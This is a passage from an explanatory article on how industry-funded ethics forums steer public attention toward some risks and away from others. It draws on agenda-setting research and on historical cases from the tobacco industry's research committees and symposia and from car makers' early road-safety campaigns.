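# How industry-hosted ethics forums shape which AI risks get public attention

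## What an industry-hosted ethics forum is and how it can set an agenda

An industry-hosted ethics forum is a panel, council, conference or association that firms convene or mainly fund to discuss the ethics or risks of a product they sell. Tobacco companies, car makers and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have set up such bodies. These forums can be useful because the people who build a product often know most about how it can go wrong, and outside advisers may catch what staff have missed. Critics reply that a company that hosts the discussion of its own risks can also choose which risks are discussed. Some accuse firms of "ethics washing", which means using ethics activity to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing what they do.

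A narrower criticism is that these forums favour vivid dilemmas, meaning dramatic, easily pictured choices or catastrophes that hold attention regardless of how often they occur. On this view, people meanwhile lose sight of mundane systemic failures, the usually repeated and seldom dramatic harms that come from ordinary design, testing, staffing, maintenance or management. The usual example of a vivid dilemma is the driverless car that must choose whom to hit. It derives from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Whether discussion of that car crowded out discussion of software testing is a factual question, but it takes some care to specify what evidence would answer it.

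### Four common forms

The most familiar form is probably the company advisory council, in which a firm recruits outsiders to advise it. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, set up an AI ethics board of this kind in 2018. In an industry association, competitors pool money and staff. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable AI models. Firms also sponsor conferences and research programmes, as American cigarette makers did when they created a research committee in 1954. The loosest arrangement is the public event series, such as the OpenAI Forum talks, where a company invites speakers and an audience but nobody has to produce any advice.

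Some bodies fit two of these forms. The definition depends on who convenes the forum and who pays for it. It includes an association with charities among its members if companies supply most of the money, but excludes a university conference with one corporate sponsor among many. Calling a forum industry-hosted is not a judgment about the quality of the work or the good faith of the people doing it.

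### Influence over what people think about

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people think about, rather than what they conclude. The idea comes from research on news. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) studied the 1968 US presidential campaign in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They asked 100 voters who had not yet settled on a candidate which issues mattered most, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of the newspapers, news magazines and network newscasts that served the town. They compared how much emphasis the news and the voters gave to five issues: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. For major news items, the correlation was +0.967, where +1 would be a perfect match.

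That number is limited evidence because it rests on five issues in one town over about a month. It also compares group totals, so it cannot show that a particular voter who read about crime came to worry about crime. A single snapshot cannot settle whether editors led the voters or followed them, either. A decade later, Iyengar and colleagues (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, still saw "considerable confusion" in the field, partly over the direction of cause. They altered real newscasts and showed them to volunteers over several days, and viewers who saw more about a problem generally came to rate it as more important. In a later review, McCombs reported that the vast majority of comparisons between news and public rankings give correlations of +0.50 or better. The correlation between news magazine coverage and Gallup poll trends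 across the 1960s was +0.78, while a study in Machida City, Japan, found only +0.39. The effect seems real but usually weaker than in Chapel Hill.

Agenda-setting is also slow. *Tracing the Time Lag in Agenda-Setting* (Stone and McCombs, 1981) used data from Charlotte and Syracuse to estimate that a topic takes two to six months to become one of the public's top few concerns.

None of this research is about ethics forums. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, describes a chain in which interest groups raise and define issues, news media select and amplify some of them for citizens and policymakers, and government budgets reflect the final outcome. Each stage has room for fewer issues than the last. A company forum enters near the start, as one of many sources of topics, though often with better access than most. Maratea, in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*,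 distinguishes outsiders, who need press coverage to get a hearing, from insiders, whose ties to policymakers let them make their case in private. Large firms are usually insiders. A forum could therefore shift a regulator's priorities with almost no press coverage, and counting articles would then miss the effect.

Framing, as distinct from agenda-setting, is presenting an issue so that some causes and remedies stand out and others recede. Research on the two has converged. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount in *Agenda-Setting Research* that scholars moved from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of their attributes, which is close to studying framing. In a hypothetical case, organisers influence the agenda by putting driverless-car crashes on a conference programme. If the speakers then treat a crash as a moral choice made in software, the obvious remedy is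 a better rule for choosing, but if they treat it as a braking failure, the obvious remedy is a recall. The topic and the number of headlines could be the same either way, so some of what critics describe as lost attention may be a change of frame.

### What never comes up

Power over an agenda includes the power to keep issues off it. In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that colleagues who measured power by watching who won open disputes missed the disputes that never started. Their work gave rise to the term "non-decision," which means keeping an issue from coming up for decision. This can happen through shared values and routine procedures as well as through orders. They gave the example of a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects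 no one else to agree.

When people stay quiet without being told to, the minutes of a meeting show nothing, so nondecisions are hard to use as evidence. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of Bachrach and Baratz, objects that the term conflates covert control with a more general "mobilization of bias", a tilt in an institution's habits that no one in particular directs. The objection applies to company forums. Suppose an advisory council never discusses the working conditions of the people who label a company's training data. The charter may exclude the subject, the chair may have struck it from a draft agenda, or the members may all be computer scientists who never thought of it. An outsider couldn't tell these cases apart, even though the subject was shut out only in the first two.

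Another difficulty is that every forum leaves out nearly every possible topic. An omission becomes interesting when someone had reason to raise the topic and something prevented the forum from taking it up. For example, a member may have proposed it and been turned down, or the charter may have excluded it while accident reports were already accumulating.

A sponsor's intent and a forum's effect need separate evidence, because either can exist without the other. Evidence of intent includes internal memos, budgets, draft charters and testimony from people who planned the forum. Evidence of effect comes from what other people went on to discuss, fund or regulate. A firm may set out to distract the public and fail because no journalists attend. A sincere firm may invite philosophers because they seem the natural people to ask about ethics, and the philosophers may talk about dilemmas because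 that is what they work on. Claims of regulatory capture, in which regulation favors the regulated industry over the public, also need evidence of effect, since a memo showing that a firm hoped for capture does not show that it happened.

### Limited room

The best-known explanation of why attention to one risk can reduce attention to another comes from *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988). It treats public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas". These include legislatures, courts and the news media and, in Maratea's list of Hilgartner and Bosk's examples, the research community, professional societies and private foundations. An ethics forum would fit well among these.

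Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at one time. *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States* (Shaimaa and Bialous, 2023) applies the theory to a neglected health problem and lists some units for measuring capacity: airtime, space, staff and money for institutions, and energy or compassion for individuals. Zhu reported that a network newscast in his day had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of *The New York Times* usually ran seven or eight. Survey respondents who could name as many important issues as they liked named four or five at most, on average.

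Drama, novelty and a fit with current political and cultural preoccupations help a problem win a place, while too much repetition hurts it. On Shaimaa and Bialous's reading of the theory, success has no substantial correlation with how many people a problem affects or how much harm it does. If that is right, a vivid dilemma ordinarily gets more attention than a mundane systemic failure, even without any company's involvement. Anyone who blames a forum for the result has to show that it added to the advantage the dilemma already had.

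Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned part of this account into a small mathematical model. Let v(t) be a topic's share of all attention at time t. The topic's provisional score for the next step is

p(t+1) = v(t) + α[v(t) − v(t−1)] + ε

where α is the strength of the boost that rising topics receive and ε is random noise, standing for all outside influences. A score below zero drops the topic from the arena and a new one takes its place. Dividing each remaining score by the sum of all the scores then gives the new shares, which add up to 1. With a large α, a topic that has begun to climb climbs faster until it runs out of room. A well-timed conference might, on this picture, matter more than the size of its audience suggests, because it could supply the first push. But the division in the last step guarantees that one topic's gain is another's loss. Castaldo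 and colleagues assumed scarcity, and were open about offering a toy model, so their equations cannot count as evidence that attention really is scarce.

The evidence on whether issues compete for public attention is mixed. Zhu compared weekly counts of front-page and network news stories with national polls on the three issues that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. In some pairs, each issue drew concern away from the other, while in others only one did. An early version of his analysis also suggested that studies of a single issue had overstated the influence of news coverage by between 30% and 78% by leaving out competing issues. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, examined the US public agenda from 1958 to 2020 and still called it an unsettled question whether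 issues mostly compete or mostly help each other gain attention. It is quite possible that attention to one AI risk helps another. For example, a reporter who first covers driverless cars because of a moral puzzle may go on to write about their brakes.

### Displacement, and what would prove it

Displacement is a fall in attention to one risk caused by attention to another, compared with what would otherwise have happened. That comparison is the most important part of the definition, as an invented example shows.

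Suppose newspapers run 40 stories about a product in one year, 10 of them on maintenance failures. The manufacturers then host a series of ethics conferences about a striking dilemma, and the next year there are 100 stories, 12 of them on maintenance. The number of maintenance stories has risen, but their share of coverage has fallen from 25% to 12%, and a critic could chart only the share to show a steep decline. The table also gives two guesses at what the second year's coverage would have been without the conferences.

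| | Maintenance | Dilemma | Other | All stories | Maintenance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 25% |
| Second year, as it happened | 12 | 50 | 38 | 100 | 12% |
| Second year without the conferences, guess A | 12 | 0 | 38 | 50 | 24% |
| Second year without the conferences, guess B | 20 | 0 | 38 | 58 | 34% |

Under guess A, the dilemma stories added to the other coverage and displaced none of it. Under guess B, reporters would have written 20 maintenance stories, perhaps because the product broke down more often that year, but they wrote only 12, so the dilemma stories displaced eight. The observed figures are the same under both guesses, so neither a falling share nor a rising count is enough to show whether displacement occurred.

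Choosing between A and B requires an estimate of how much coverage maintenance would have received that year without the dilemma. The estimate can come from a similar product, or another country, where failures were as frequent but the dilemma never caught on. A long run of earlier data also helps if coverage of maintenance tracked the number of breakdowns until the dilemma arrived. The best evidence would be a direct record of a swap, such as an editor's or committee clerk's note that one item was dropped to make room for the other. Such records are most likely where capacity is fixed. A legislative hearing has limited hours and a safety regulator has a limited number of engineers, whereas the total number of articles about a product can grow.

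### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply to a tobacco symposium and to an AI company's council.

1. Who chose the topics? A council that can only answer what the company puts to it differs a good deal from one with own-initiative power, the right to take up a question nobody has asked it to examine.

2. Who chose the members? It also matters who pays them and who can dismiss them, and which professions they come from, since people tend to raise the problems they know.

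3. What could the forum not discuss? Charters and confidentiality agreements give the firmest evidence. Silence by itself is weak evidence, for the reasons that trouble the idea of non-decisions generally.

4. What reached the public? Some forums publish their advice in full, and others give it privately to a firm that may or may not act on it. A forum whose work stays private can still influence company decisions or officials, but it can hardly set the public's agenda.

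5. What happened to attention afterwards? This is where a claim of displacement stands or falls, and it is usually the question with the thinnest evidence. Timing matters as well. Given the lag of two to six months that Stone and McCombs found, a burst of headlines in the week of a conference is a poor guide to what the public will be worrying about by the end of the year.

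## Tobacco: the 1954 research committee and the secondhand-smoke symposia

Researchers can answer those five questions most fully for tobacco, because lawsuits forced American cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents. Researchers can compare what the companies said publicly about their forums with what their executives and lawyers wrote to each other at the time.

### The committee and its advertisement

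By late 1953, researchers had published at least five population studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer, and others had identified cancer-causing substances in the smoke. That December, the heads of the big American cigarette companies turned to Hill and Knowlton. Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* describes it as already the most influential public relations firm in the country, with steel, oil and aircraft companies among its clients. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, the firm advised the companies to say that more research was needed rather than deny the findings. Its founder, John Hill, also proposed that the industry pay for the research. Brandt, quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, says this appealed because it implied that the existing studies were inadequate and made the companies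 look like committed participants in the science.

The companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) on 4 January 1954 in an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. They promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", under a scientist of national reputation and an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette trade. In the same advertisement, they told readers that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about them and that nobody had proved cigarettes were one of them.

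Asking for more research in 1954 was defensible in itself. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal court opinion that found the tobacco companies had schemed to defraud smokers, Kessler (2006) accepts that there was no scientific consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. The fraud lay in the companies' public denials, which Kessler found began as a joint campaign in the 1950s, of a link between smoking and disease that they recognised in their own internal documents.

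The committee formally kept its promise of an independent board. Its members were respected researchers, and the scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had earlier run a national cancer society and thought heredity explained much of cancer. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that his associate director, Robert Hockett, came from the sugar industry's research foundation. One board member, William Reinhoff, told the *Washington Post* in late 1954 that he did "not believe that cigarette smoking has anything whatever to do with lung cancer", according to the source notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a book about the denial of climate science. A sponsor that picks a director with a sincere interest in heredity can expect a good deal of research on heredity without telling anyone what to think.

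### Which questions got money

According to internal files from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, the committee's purpose was public relations. Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the companies wanted to convince the public that nobody had proved the hazards of smoking. Tobacco Tactics adds that the committee looked for other explanations of cancer instead of studying its link to cigarettes.

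The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), and from 1966 industry lawyers, rather than its scientific advisory board, made many of its funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the CTR awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects", which lawyers helped to choose, design and publicise. Law firms representing the companies also paid for research of their own. Some of it examined whether genes, stress or a low-protein diet could explain illnesses that other scientists blamed on smoking.

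Any careful scientist would want to rule out factors like these, called confounders, so a single grant for work on stress is weak evidence of motive. Who picked the projects, and why, is stronger evidence. In a 1978 memo quoted by Bero, Ernest Pepples, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, told his chairman that CTR had started "as a public relations effort" and that its special projects had since served to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in lawsuits or before legislators. Critics of most forums have to infer that kind of motive.

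By then the companies had a second problem: evidence that secondhand smoke harmed other people, which threatened the argument that smoking was a personal choice. Secondhand smoke, also called passive smoking or environmental tobacco smoke, is the smoke that drifts off a burning cigarette and that smokers breathe out. In 1988 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard set up the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) to fund work on the air in buildings, and it too had two routes to a grant. A science advisory board reviewed projects worth $11.2 million between 1989 and 1993, and 70% of these examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A board of tobacco executives reviewed another $4.0 million worth. Almost two-thirds of the executives' projects concerned secondhand smoke, but most measured people's exposure to it rather than whether it made them ill. In 1992 CIAR dropped tobacco smoke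 from its mission statement.

Bero suspects that the first set of grants bought credibility and drew attention towards other pollutants, while the second supplied data for hearings. The later use of the work fits her reading. Six researchers with CIAR money testified at government hearings, and all supported the industry's position. One CIAR-funded study concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking. Witnesses had cited it to several agencies by the time a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in it. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) describes another exposure study, which concluded that people breathed in less smoke at work than at home. From 1996 the industry used it to argue that workplace restrictions were unnecessary. Even an accurate measurement of exposure would not have shown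 how much exposure is dangerous.

The grants show a sponsor choosing questions according to how useful the answers would be, but none of this shows that research on secondhand smoke shrank. The companies might not have spent CIAR's money on the health effects of smoking under any arrangement, and other funders continued to pay for their own studies.

### How a symposium became evidence

A symposium yields a whole volume of articles, while a research grant may take years to yield one. Bero counts 11 symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings appeared between 1965 and 1993. The tobacco industry or its affiliates sponsored six of them, two without open acknowledgement. Companies sometimes sent the money through an independent organisation so that their names would not appear.

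The industry also used CTR special-project money to pay scientists to prepare talks and travel to conferences. For *Tobacco industry efforts at discrediting scientific knowledge of environmental tobacco smoke*, Drope and Chapman (2001) searched company files, mostly from 1985 to 1995, and found that the industry had built networks of scientists who already thought secondhand smoke was a minor risk. Lawyers strongly influenced which research these networks pursued.

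Six of the 11 symposium proceedings appeared as special issues of medical journals and five as books, and none were peer-reviewed. A special issue still carries the journal's name, so a reader who saw one of its papers in a reference list could easily have mistaken it for an ordinary peer-reviewed article.

Industry representatives then cited the papers to regulators as if they were peer-reviewed, usually without mentioning who had paid for the meeting. They used the papers to dispute published studies and government risk assessments. The most important of those assessments came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in 1992 classified secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen. Bero, a critic of the companies, writes that some of the industry's points were valid and that the EPA improved its report by responding to them. She also thinks the volume of industry comments probably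 delayed the report. The time agency scientists spent answering those comments is about the nearest thing to displacement in this record, though nobody seems to have measured how much other work it displaced.

### What the symposium papers were about

In 1994 Bero, Alison Galbraith and Drummond Rennie compared all 297 articles from the symposia with a random sample of 100 journal articles on secondhand smoke from the same period.

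| | Symposium articles (297) | Journal articles (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the industry that secondhand smoke is not harmful | 46% | 20% |
| Assessed health effects | 22% | 49% |
| Disclosed a source of funding | 22% | 60% |
| Had an author with tobacco industry ties | 35% | 6% |
| Reviewed earlier work instead of reporting new research | 41% | 10% |

For the question of who sets an agenda, the line on health effects matters more than the first line of figures, on agreement with the industry, which people usually quote. An author who writes about how to ventilate an office may never mention health, without saying anything false or taking a side, whereas one who argues that secondhand smoke is harmless at least addresses the question of harm. The agenda effect is that someone who relied on the symposium volumes would have met the health question less than half as often as someone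 who read the journals.

The 297 articles seem to come from all 11 symposia, including the five that the industry did not sponsor, so the figures do not describe sponsored symposia alone. If the unsponsored meetings resembled the journals, the gap between sponsored symposia and journals is larger than the table shows. The percentages also do not establish that the symposia displaced papers on health effects. Roughly 65 symposium articles did assess health effects, and the others may have been papers that nobody would otherwise have written.

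*Scientific quality of original research articles on environmental tobacco smoke* (Barnes and Bero, 1997) compared 68 symposium articles with 68 peer-reviewed ones from 1980 to 1994. Two reviewers, who did not know the hypotheses and could not see who had written each article, scored its quality from 0 to 1. The symposium articles scored lower, even after adjustment for study design, topic, conclusion and acknowledged funding. Once place of publication was taken into account, quality had no association with acknowledged funding, including industry funding. It also had no association with whether an article found secondhand smoke harmful.

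The result calls for some caution because the study could count only funding that authors disclosed, and few symposium authors disclosed any. Still, it makes sense if sponsors got what they wanted through the choice of question and the interpretation of the results, since neither requires a badly designed study. Barnes and Bero found something similar the following year in 106 review articles. The odds that a review would conclude passive smoking was harmless were about 88 times as high when its author had industry ties. The estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 16 to 477, but even the low end is large. Neither the quality of a review nor peer review made a detectable difference to its conclusion.

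Disclosure is also a weak safeguard. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama reported that the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the usual risk of lung cancer. Hong and Bero's *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* describes how the companies produced a rival study in Japan. A Philip Morris memo raised the idea of crediting the project to the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) to "hide" industry involvement. In the end the companies paid directly, one of their law firms managed the work, and British American Tobacco's chief scientist directed it from behind the scenes. The only listed author was an industry consultant. The published paper acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry", but this gave readers almost no information about who had run the study. One of the Japanese investigators later reported that the paper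 had left out data and that the full data changed its conclusion.

### The Rylander symposia

Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish toxicologist with posts in Gothenburg and Geneva, organised two of the meetings on secondhand smoke. From 1972 he had a consultancy agreement with Philip Morris that contained a secrecy clause. The University of Geneva's *Report of the inquiry into the case concerning Prof. Ragnar Rylander* (2004) reconstructs both meetings from company letters.

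Rylander proposed the first secondhand-smoke symposium in 1973. Philip Morris agreed and offered the University of Geneva $30,000 through a Swiss subsidiary, and the meeting took place in Bermuda the next year. The company's research director hoped for a document that would "quiet some of the hysteria" about passive smoking. A ghostwriter at the company's research centre drafted the report for publication under Rylander's name. Another company researcher suggested adding a paragraph clearing tobacco smoke of blame, but Rylander advised against it because it might make the other participants suspicious. The journal *Science* rejected the report, but in 1977 Philip Morris's research director quoted it to a *Los Angeles Times* journalist as showing that the general population ran no risk of chronic lung disease from other people's smoke.

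Shook, Hardy and Bacon, a law firm that worked for the industry, suggested another symposium in 1980. The science had moved against the companies by the time serious planning began. Rylander warned that no meeting could now give secondhand smoke a "clean bill of health", but he thought he could bring some healthy scepticism to the claims about it. Executives worried about who might speak, especially Hirayama and Lawrence Garfinkel of the American Cancer Society, who had each published a large study. In January 1982 one of the lawyers wrote to Philip Morris that Rylander had been "very receptive to suggestions" and would not invite either man. Without such a letter, outsiders can usually only guess why a forum never heard from someone.

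Rylander sent the invitations on behalf of the universities of Geneva and Gothenburg. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, paid for the meeting through a grant to the University of Geneva. Rylander had wanted CTR to pay instead, since some people might regard the Institute's money as "tainted". The meeting took place in Geneva in 1983, and the university decided against a press release. The proceedings came out in 1984 as a supplement to a journal of respiratory medicine, with a sceptical introduction by Rylander. The industry sent copies to officials and the press, and R. J. Reynolds quoted his summary in an advertisement to argue that science had not established any increased risk to non-smokers.

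When the EPA asked for comments on a draft of its assessment in 1990, Rylander consulted Philip Morris and the law firm and then submitted a critique arguing that diet might explain the apparent harm. He already knew of unpublished animal experiments at a Philip Morris laboratory in Germany, which had shown that smoke from the burning tip of a cigarette did more damage than the smoke a smoker inhales. Those experiments are the plainest case in the Rylander files of an issue kept off the agenda, because the company withheld the findings from the people deciding what to do about smoke. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* puts his fees and other compensation from the company at $150,000 a year from the 1980s.

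The affair became public when two Swiss anti-smoking campaigners, Pascal Diethelm and Jean-Charles Rielle, accused Rylander of being secretly employed by the industry and of "unprecedented scientific fraud". He sued them for defamation and lost in December 2003. The University of Geneva commission then concluded that he had acted as a sponsored agent of the industry, as an organiser of symposia and as an expert. It faulted him for concealing how closely he worked with the companies, not for his opinions or for taking tobacco money.

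Rylander replied that colleagues had largely known of his links, that such funding was normal at the time, that other scientists shared his doubts and that his accusers had read the documents selectively. Parts of this deserve some weight. Two former associates told the inquiry that he had not hidden the relationship, and much of the evidence did come from his accusers, Diethelm and Rielle. But a colleague remembered him denying that he received tobacco funding. In 1997 he had also written to Philip Morris that he avoided meeting outsiders in the company of its executives, "to retain as far as possible the image as an independent scientist", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that colleagues largely knew of the relationship.

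### ARISE and the subject of pleasure

The symposia on secondhand smoke disputed the evidence of harm. Another industry-backed group, Associates for Research in Substances of Enjoyment (ARISE), tried to change the subject. Several tobacco companies formed it in response to the US Surgeon General's 1988 conclusion that nicotine was addictive. David Warburton, a tobacco-funded psychologist who considered nicotine non-addictive, led its network of academics. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* (Bartlett, Garry and McCambridge, 2023) recounts the group's history from the released files.

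The group grew out of a 1989 conference in Florence. Bartlett and colleagues call the conference a credible contribution to science, and leading addiction researchers contributed to the resulting book. The later meetings, held every two years from Venice to Kyoto, drew on a smaller and more loyal group. At a planning session in 1990, the members separated "legal, enjoyed substances" from "socially unacceptable" ones and confined themselves to the legal ones. This put cigarettes in the same category as coffee, chocolate and wine, although the Surgeon General had classed them with heroin and cocaine. The minutes refer to resisting a "Calvinistic attack" on pleasure and freedom of choice. By 1995 the group was warning of a "New Puritanism".

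This was framing in the sense introduced earlier. Treating smoking as a disease problem suggests warnings, taxes and smoke-free buildings as remedies, while treating it as a pleasure under attack from moralists suggests leaving smokers alone. ARISE also differed from the other forums in targeting "international opinion formers" rather than scientists. A 1994 brief from Fishburn Hedges, the London public relations firm that handled its publicity, set this aim. The group commissioned opinion surveys to put in press releases and judged its success largely by monitoring the media, which could not show whether readers worried less about cancer as a result.

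Of the tobacco industry's forums, ARISE came closest to presenting a vivid dilemma, because a conflict between liberty and puritanism is easy to picture and argue about. Most of the others directed attention to ventilation rates, diet and statistical error, which are far from vivid. The tobacco record therefore strongly supports the view that sponsors can steer a discussion, but only weakly supports the narrower charge that they do it with striking moral puzzles.

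### How the files came out

Industry whistleblowers began to circulate internal documents in the mid-1990s, and *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first published research on them to 1995. Many more became public in 1998, when the companies settled lawsuits with Minnesota and then with 46 other states. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that the second settlement, the Master Settlement Agreement, dissolved CTR, the Tobacco Institute and CIAR, and that Kessler's ruling later barred American companies from re-creating them. Similar activities continued under other names. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes a symposium on indoor air in Bangkok that a Philip Morris scientist co-chaired in December 1999. The following year the company started a new external research programme, and three of the six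 members of its advisory board had worked with CIAR. The tobacco treaty that governments adopted in 2003 went further by requiring them, in Article 5.3, to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

The files are much better evidence of what the companies intended than of what they achieved. They prove that companies wanted to keep a controversy alive, and it is reasonable to believe that this delayed some restrictions on smoking. But the forums did not keep the issue off the public agenda. In 1986, three years after the Geneva symposium, the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that secondhand smoke caused disease. *Print media coverage of research on passive smoking* (Kennedy and Bero, 1999) found that reporters cited few studies in support of the industry's claim that passive smoking was harmless, although they often quoted industry representatives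 who criticised other people's methods. This suggests the companies were more successful at making the science look disputed than at drawing attention away from it.

Researchers search the archive by name and keyword, so they can also miss documents they don't think to look for. Companies blacked out some pages too. In a panel in Bero's chapter, three other researchers report that they could not work out what BAT meant by "structured risk assessment", a policy it lobbied for in Europe, because every document whose title suggested it contained details had redactions.

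Few other industries have had to open their files to anything like this extent. Bero names asbestos as one that did, and historians have used internal sugar industry papers, but she knows of no equivalent for most corporate sectors. This matters for any argument by analogy, including the later "Grey Hoodie" comparison of tobacco and technology firms. TIRC had a respected board and publicly promised independence, as many honest bodies do. Researchers needed the memos to tell the difference, and they began publishing on them 41 years after the Frank Statement, so the absence of such memos from a younger industry is weak evidence either way.

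## Car makers and road safety campaigns before 1966

Historians of road safety have nothing like the tobacco archive, but they need it less because leaders of the American car industry often described their aims in speeches and trade journals. Those leaders also had no need to deny that cars killed people. According to *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of the dead in cities were pedestrians. People disagreed about who or what to blame, and over four decades the industry's trade associations helped make "careless people" the usual answer.

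### The accident news service

At the start of the 1920s, most city newspapers blamed the motorist for almost any accident. Judges usually upheld pedestrians' right to walk in the road, and some floats in city "safety week" parades showed cars as demons. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. Car interests in the city paid for a large "vote no" campaign, and voters rejected the plan by about seven to one.

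The petition frightened the industry even though the industry had won the vote. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce (NACC), which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, responded by setting up an accident news service. George Graham, the car executive behind it, objected that newspapers reported "Automobile Deaths" whether or not the driver was responsible. NACC gave newspapers blank accident forms for reporters to fill in. It then drew its own conclusions about blame and sent the papers its statistics and its proposals for preventing accidents. Graham hoped the papers would "give greater publicity to the real causes of traffic accidents". Before the first completed forms came back, he was already saying that the pedestrian was at fault in most accidents.

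By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic court magistrate, was complaining that it was "now the fashion" to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. He suspected this was a smoke screen for the industry's shortcomings. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 uses of the word in 1924, compared with 119 articles in all the years up to 1922. The timing fits Cobb's suspicion but doesn't prove it. The Chicago Motor Club had been buying newspaper space to criticise pedestrians since 1923, and many cities were running their own campaigns.

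The figures also depended a good deal on who was counting. The Chicago Motor Club blamed reckless pedestrians for almost 90 per cent of collisions between cars and people. A safety council run by Stewart-Warner, a maker of car parts, blamed the pedestrian for 727 of 1,390 deaths, or 52 per cent, according to a newspaper item headed *Jay Walker to Blame for Half of the Deaths by Auto*. Chicago's coroner blamed speeding cars. These counts cover different sets of accidents, but that alone hardly explains such a wide gap.

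### Jaywalking

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and the first jaywalkers were people who got in the way of others on the pavement. Motor clubs promoted a new meaning, someone who crosses the road at the wrong place or time. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned colleagues in 1920 that bad publicity over deaths could bring "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. He asked for less attention to speeding drivers and more to jaywalkers.

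Many of the campaigns relied on ridicule. Boy Scouts handed cards to jaywalkers, and at a New York safety parade in about 1924, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. In Los Angeles, the Automobile Club of Southern California paid for signs prohibiting jaywalking before the traffic code contained the word. A commission dominated by motoring groups then hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft new rules, which took effect in January 1925. At first, police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that passers-by would stare.

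According to Norton in ITS International's *Walk Don't Walk Actually Just Don't Walk*, a national safety conference made the Los Angeles rules the basis of a model ordinance in 1927–28, and NACC and the motor clubs promoted it across the country. The ordinance left out a Los Angeles rule that let pedestrians stop traffic by raising a hand.

Police departments, schools and local safety councils helped the industry. They all wanted fewer deaths and had their own reasons for telling people to cross at the corner. But the campaigns also changed what people thought streets were for. After a crash, people still ask whether the pedestrian should have been there, as they did in 2018 when an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona.

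### Hoover's conferences

Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, convened the first national safety conference in December 1924. Transportation History's *1924* (2021) counts more than 900 delegates. The report of the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924) lists NACC as one of nine associations that helped organise and finance the conference, alongside railway, insurance and taxi groups. The conference was therefore industry-hosted only in a loose sense. But Graham chaired its public relations committee, with a NACC official as secretary.

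Hoover told the delegates that "incompetence, carelessness and recklessness" contributed most to the deaths, and he wanted harsher punishment. He was easier on pedestrians than Graham was, and said a motorist should drive as if everything else on the road "was born foolish". The conference also recommended that a car's brakes be able to stop it within 50 feet from 20 miles per hour, and urged manufacturers to place the accelerator well away from the brake pedal. Nearly all of this was about avoiding crashes. The report went no further on protecting people during a crash than suggesting a study of bumpers.

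The first conference also enlarged Graham's committee and told it to plan the second conference by creating new committees. According to the report of the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926), six of the original eight committees had by then finished their work for the time being, including the one on the motor vehicle. The new committees covered uniform laws, enforcement, traffic facilities and the causes of accidents. A car industry official therefore led the group that set the agenda, though nothing in the report suggests that he used the position to keep vehicle design off it. The committees on insurance and education had also ended, and the second conference still heard a progress report on the vehicle.

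The committee on causes concluded that people knew very little about what caused any particular accident. Hoover told the delegates this and called for more research. In the same speech he asked for "certain and drastic penalties" for deliberate offenders, so the lack of evidence did little to weaken the emphasis on blame.

### Education, enforcement and engineering

In 1937 car makers and allied industries created the Automotive Safety Foundation. Its successor, the Roadway Safety Foundation, says it was meant to put the industry's safety effort on a permanent basis. The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked it in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024) quotes at length. He wrote that it had "no concern for the automobile per se", except that people should drive it better, maintain it and have more roads and parking for it.

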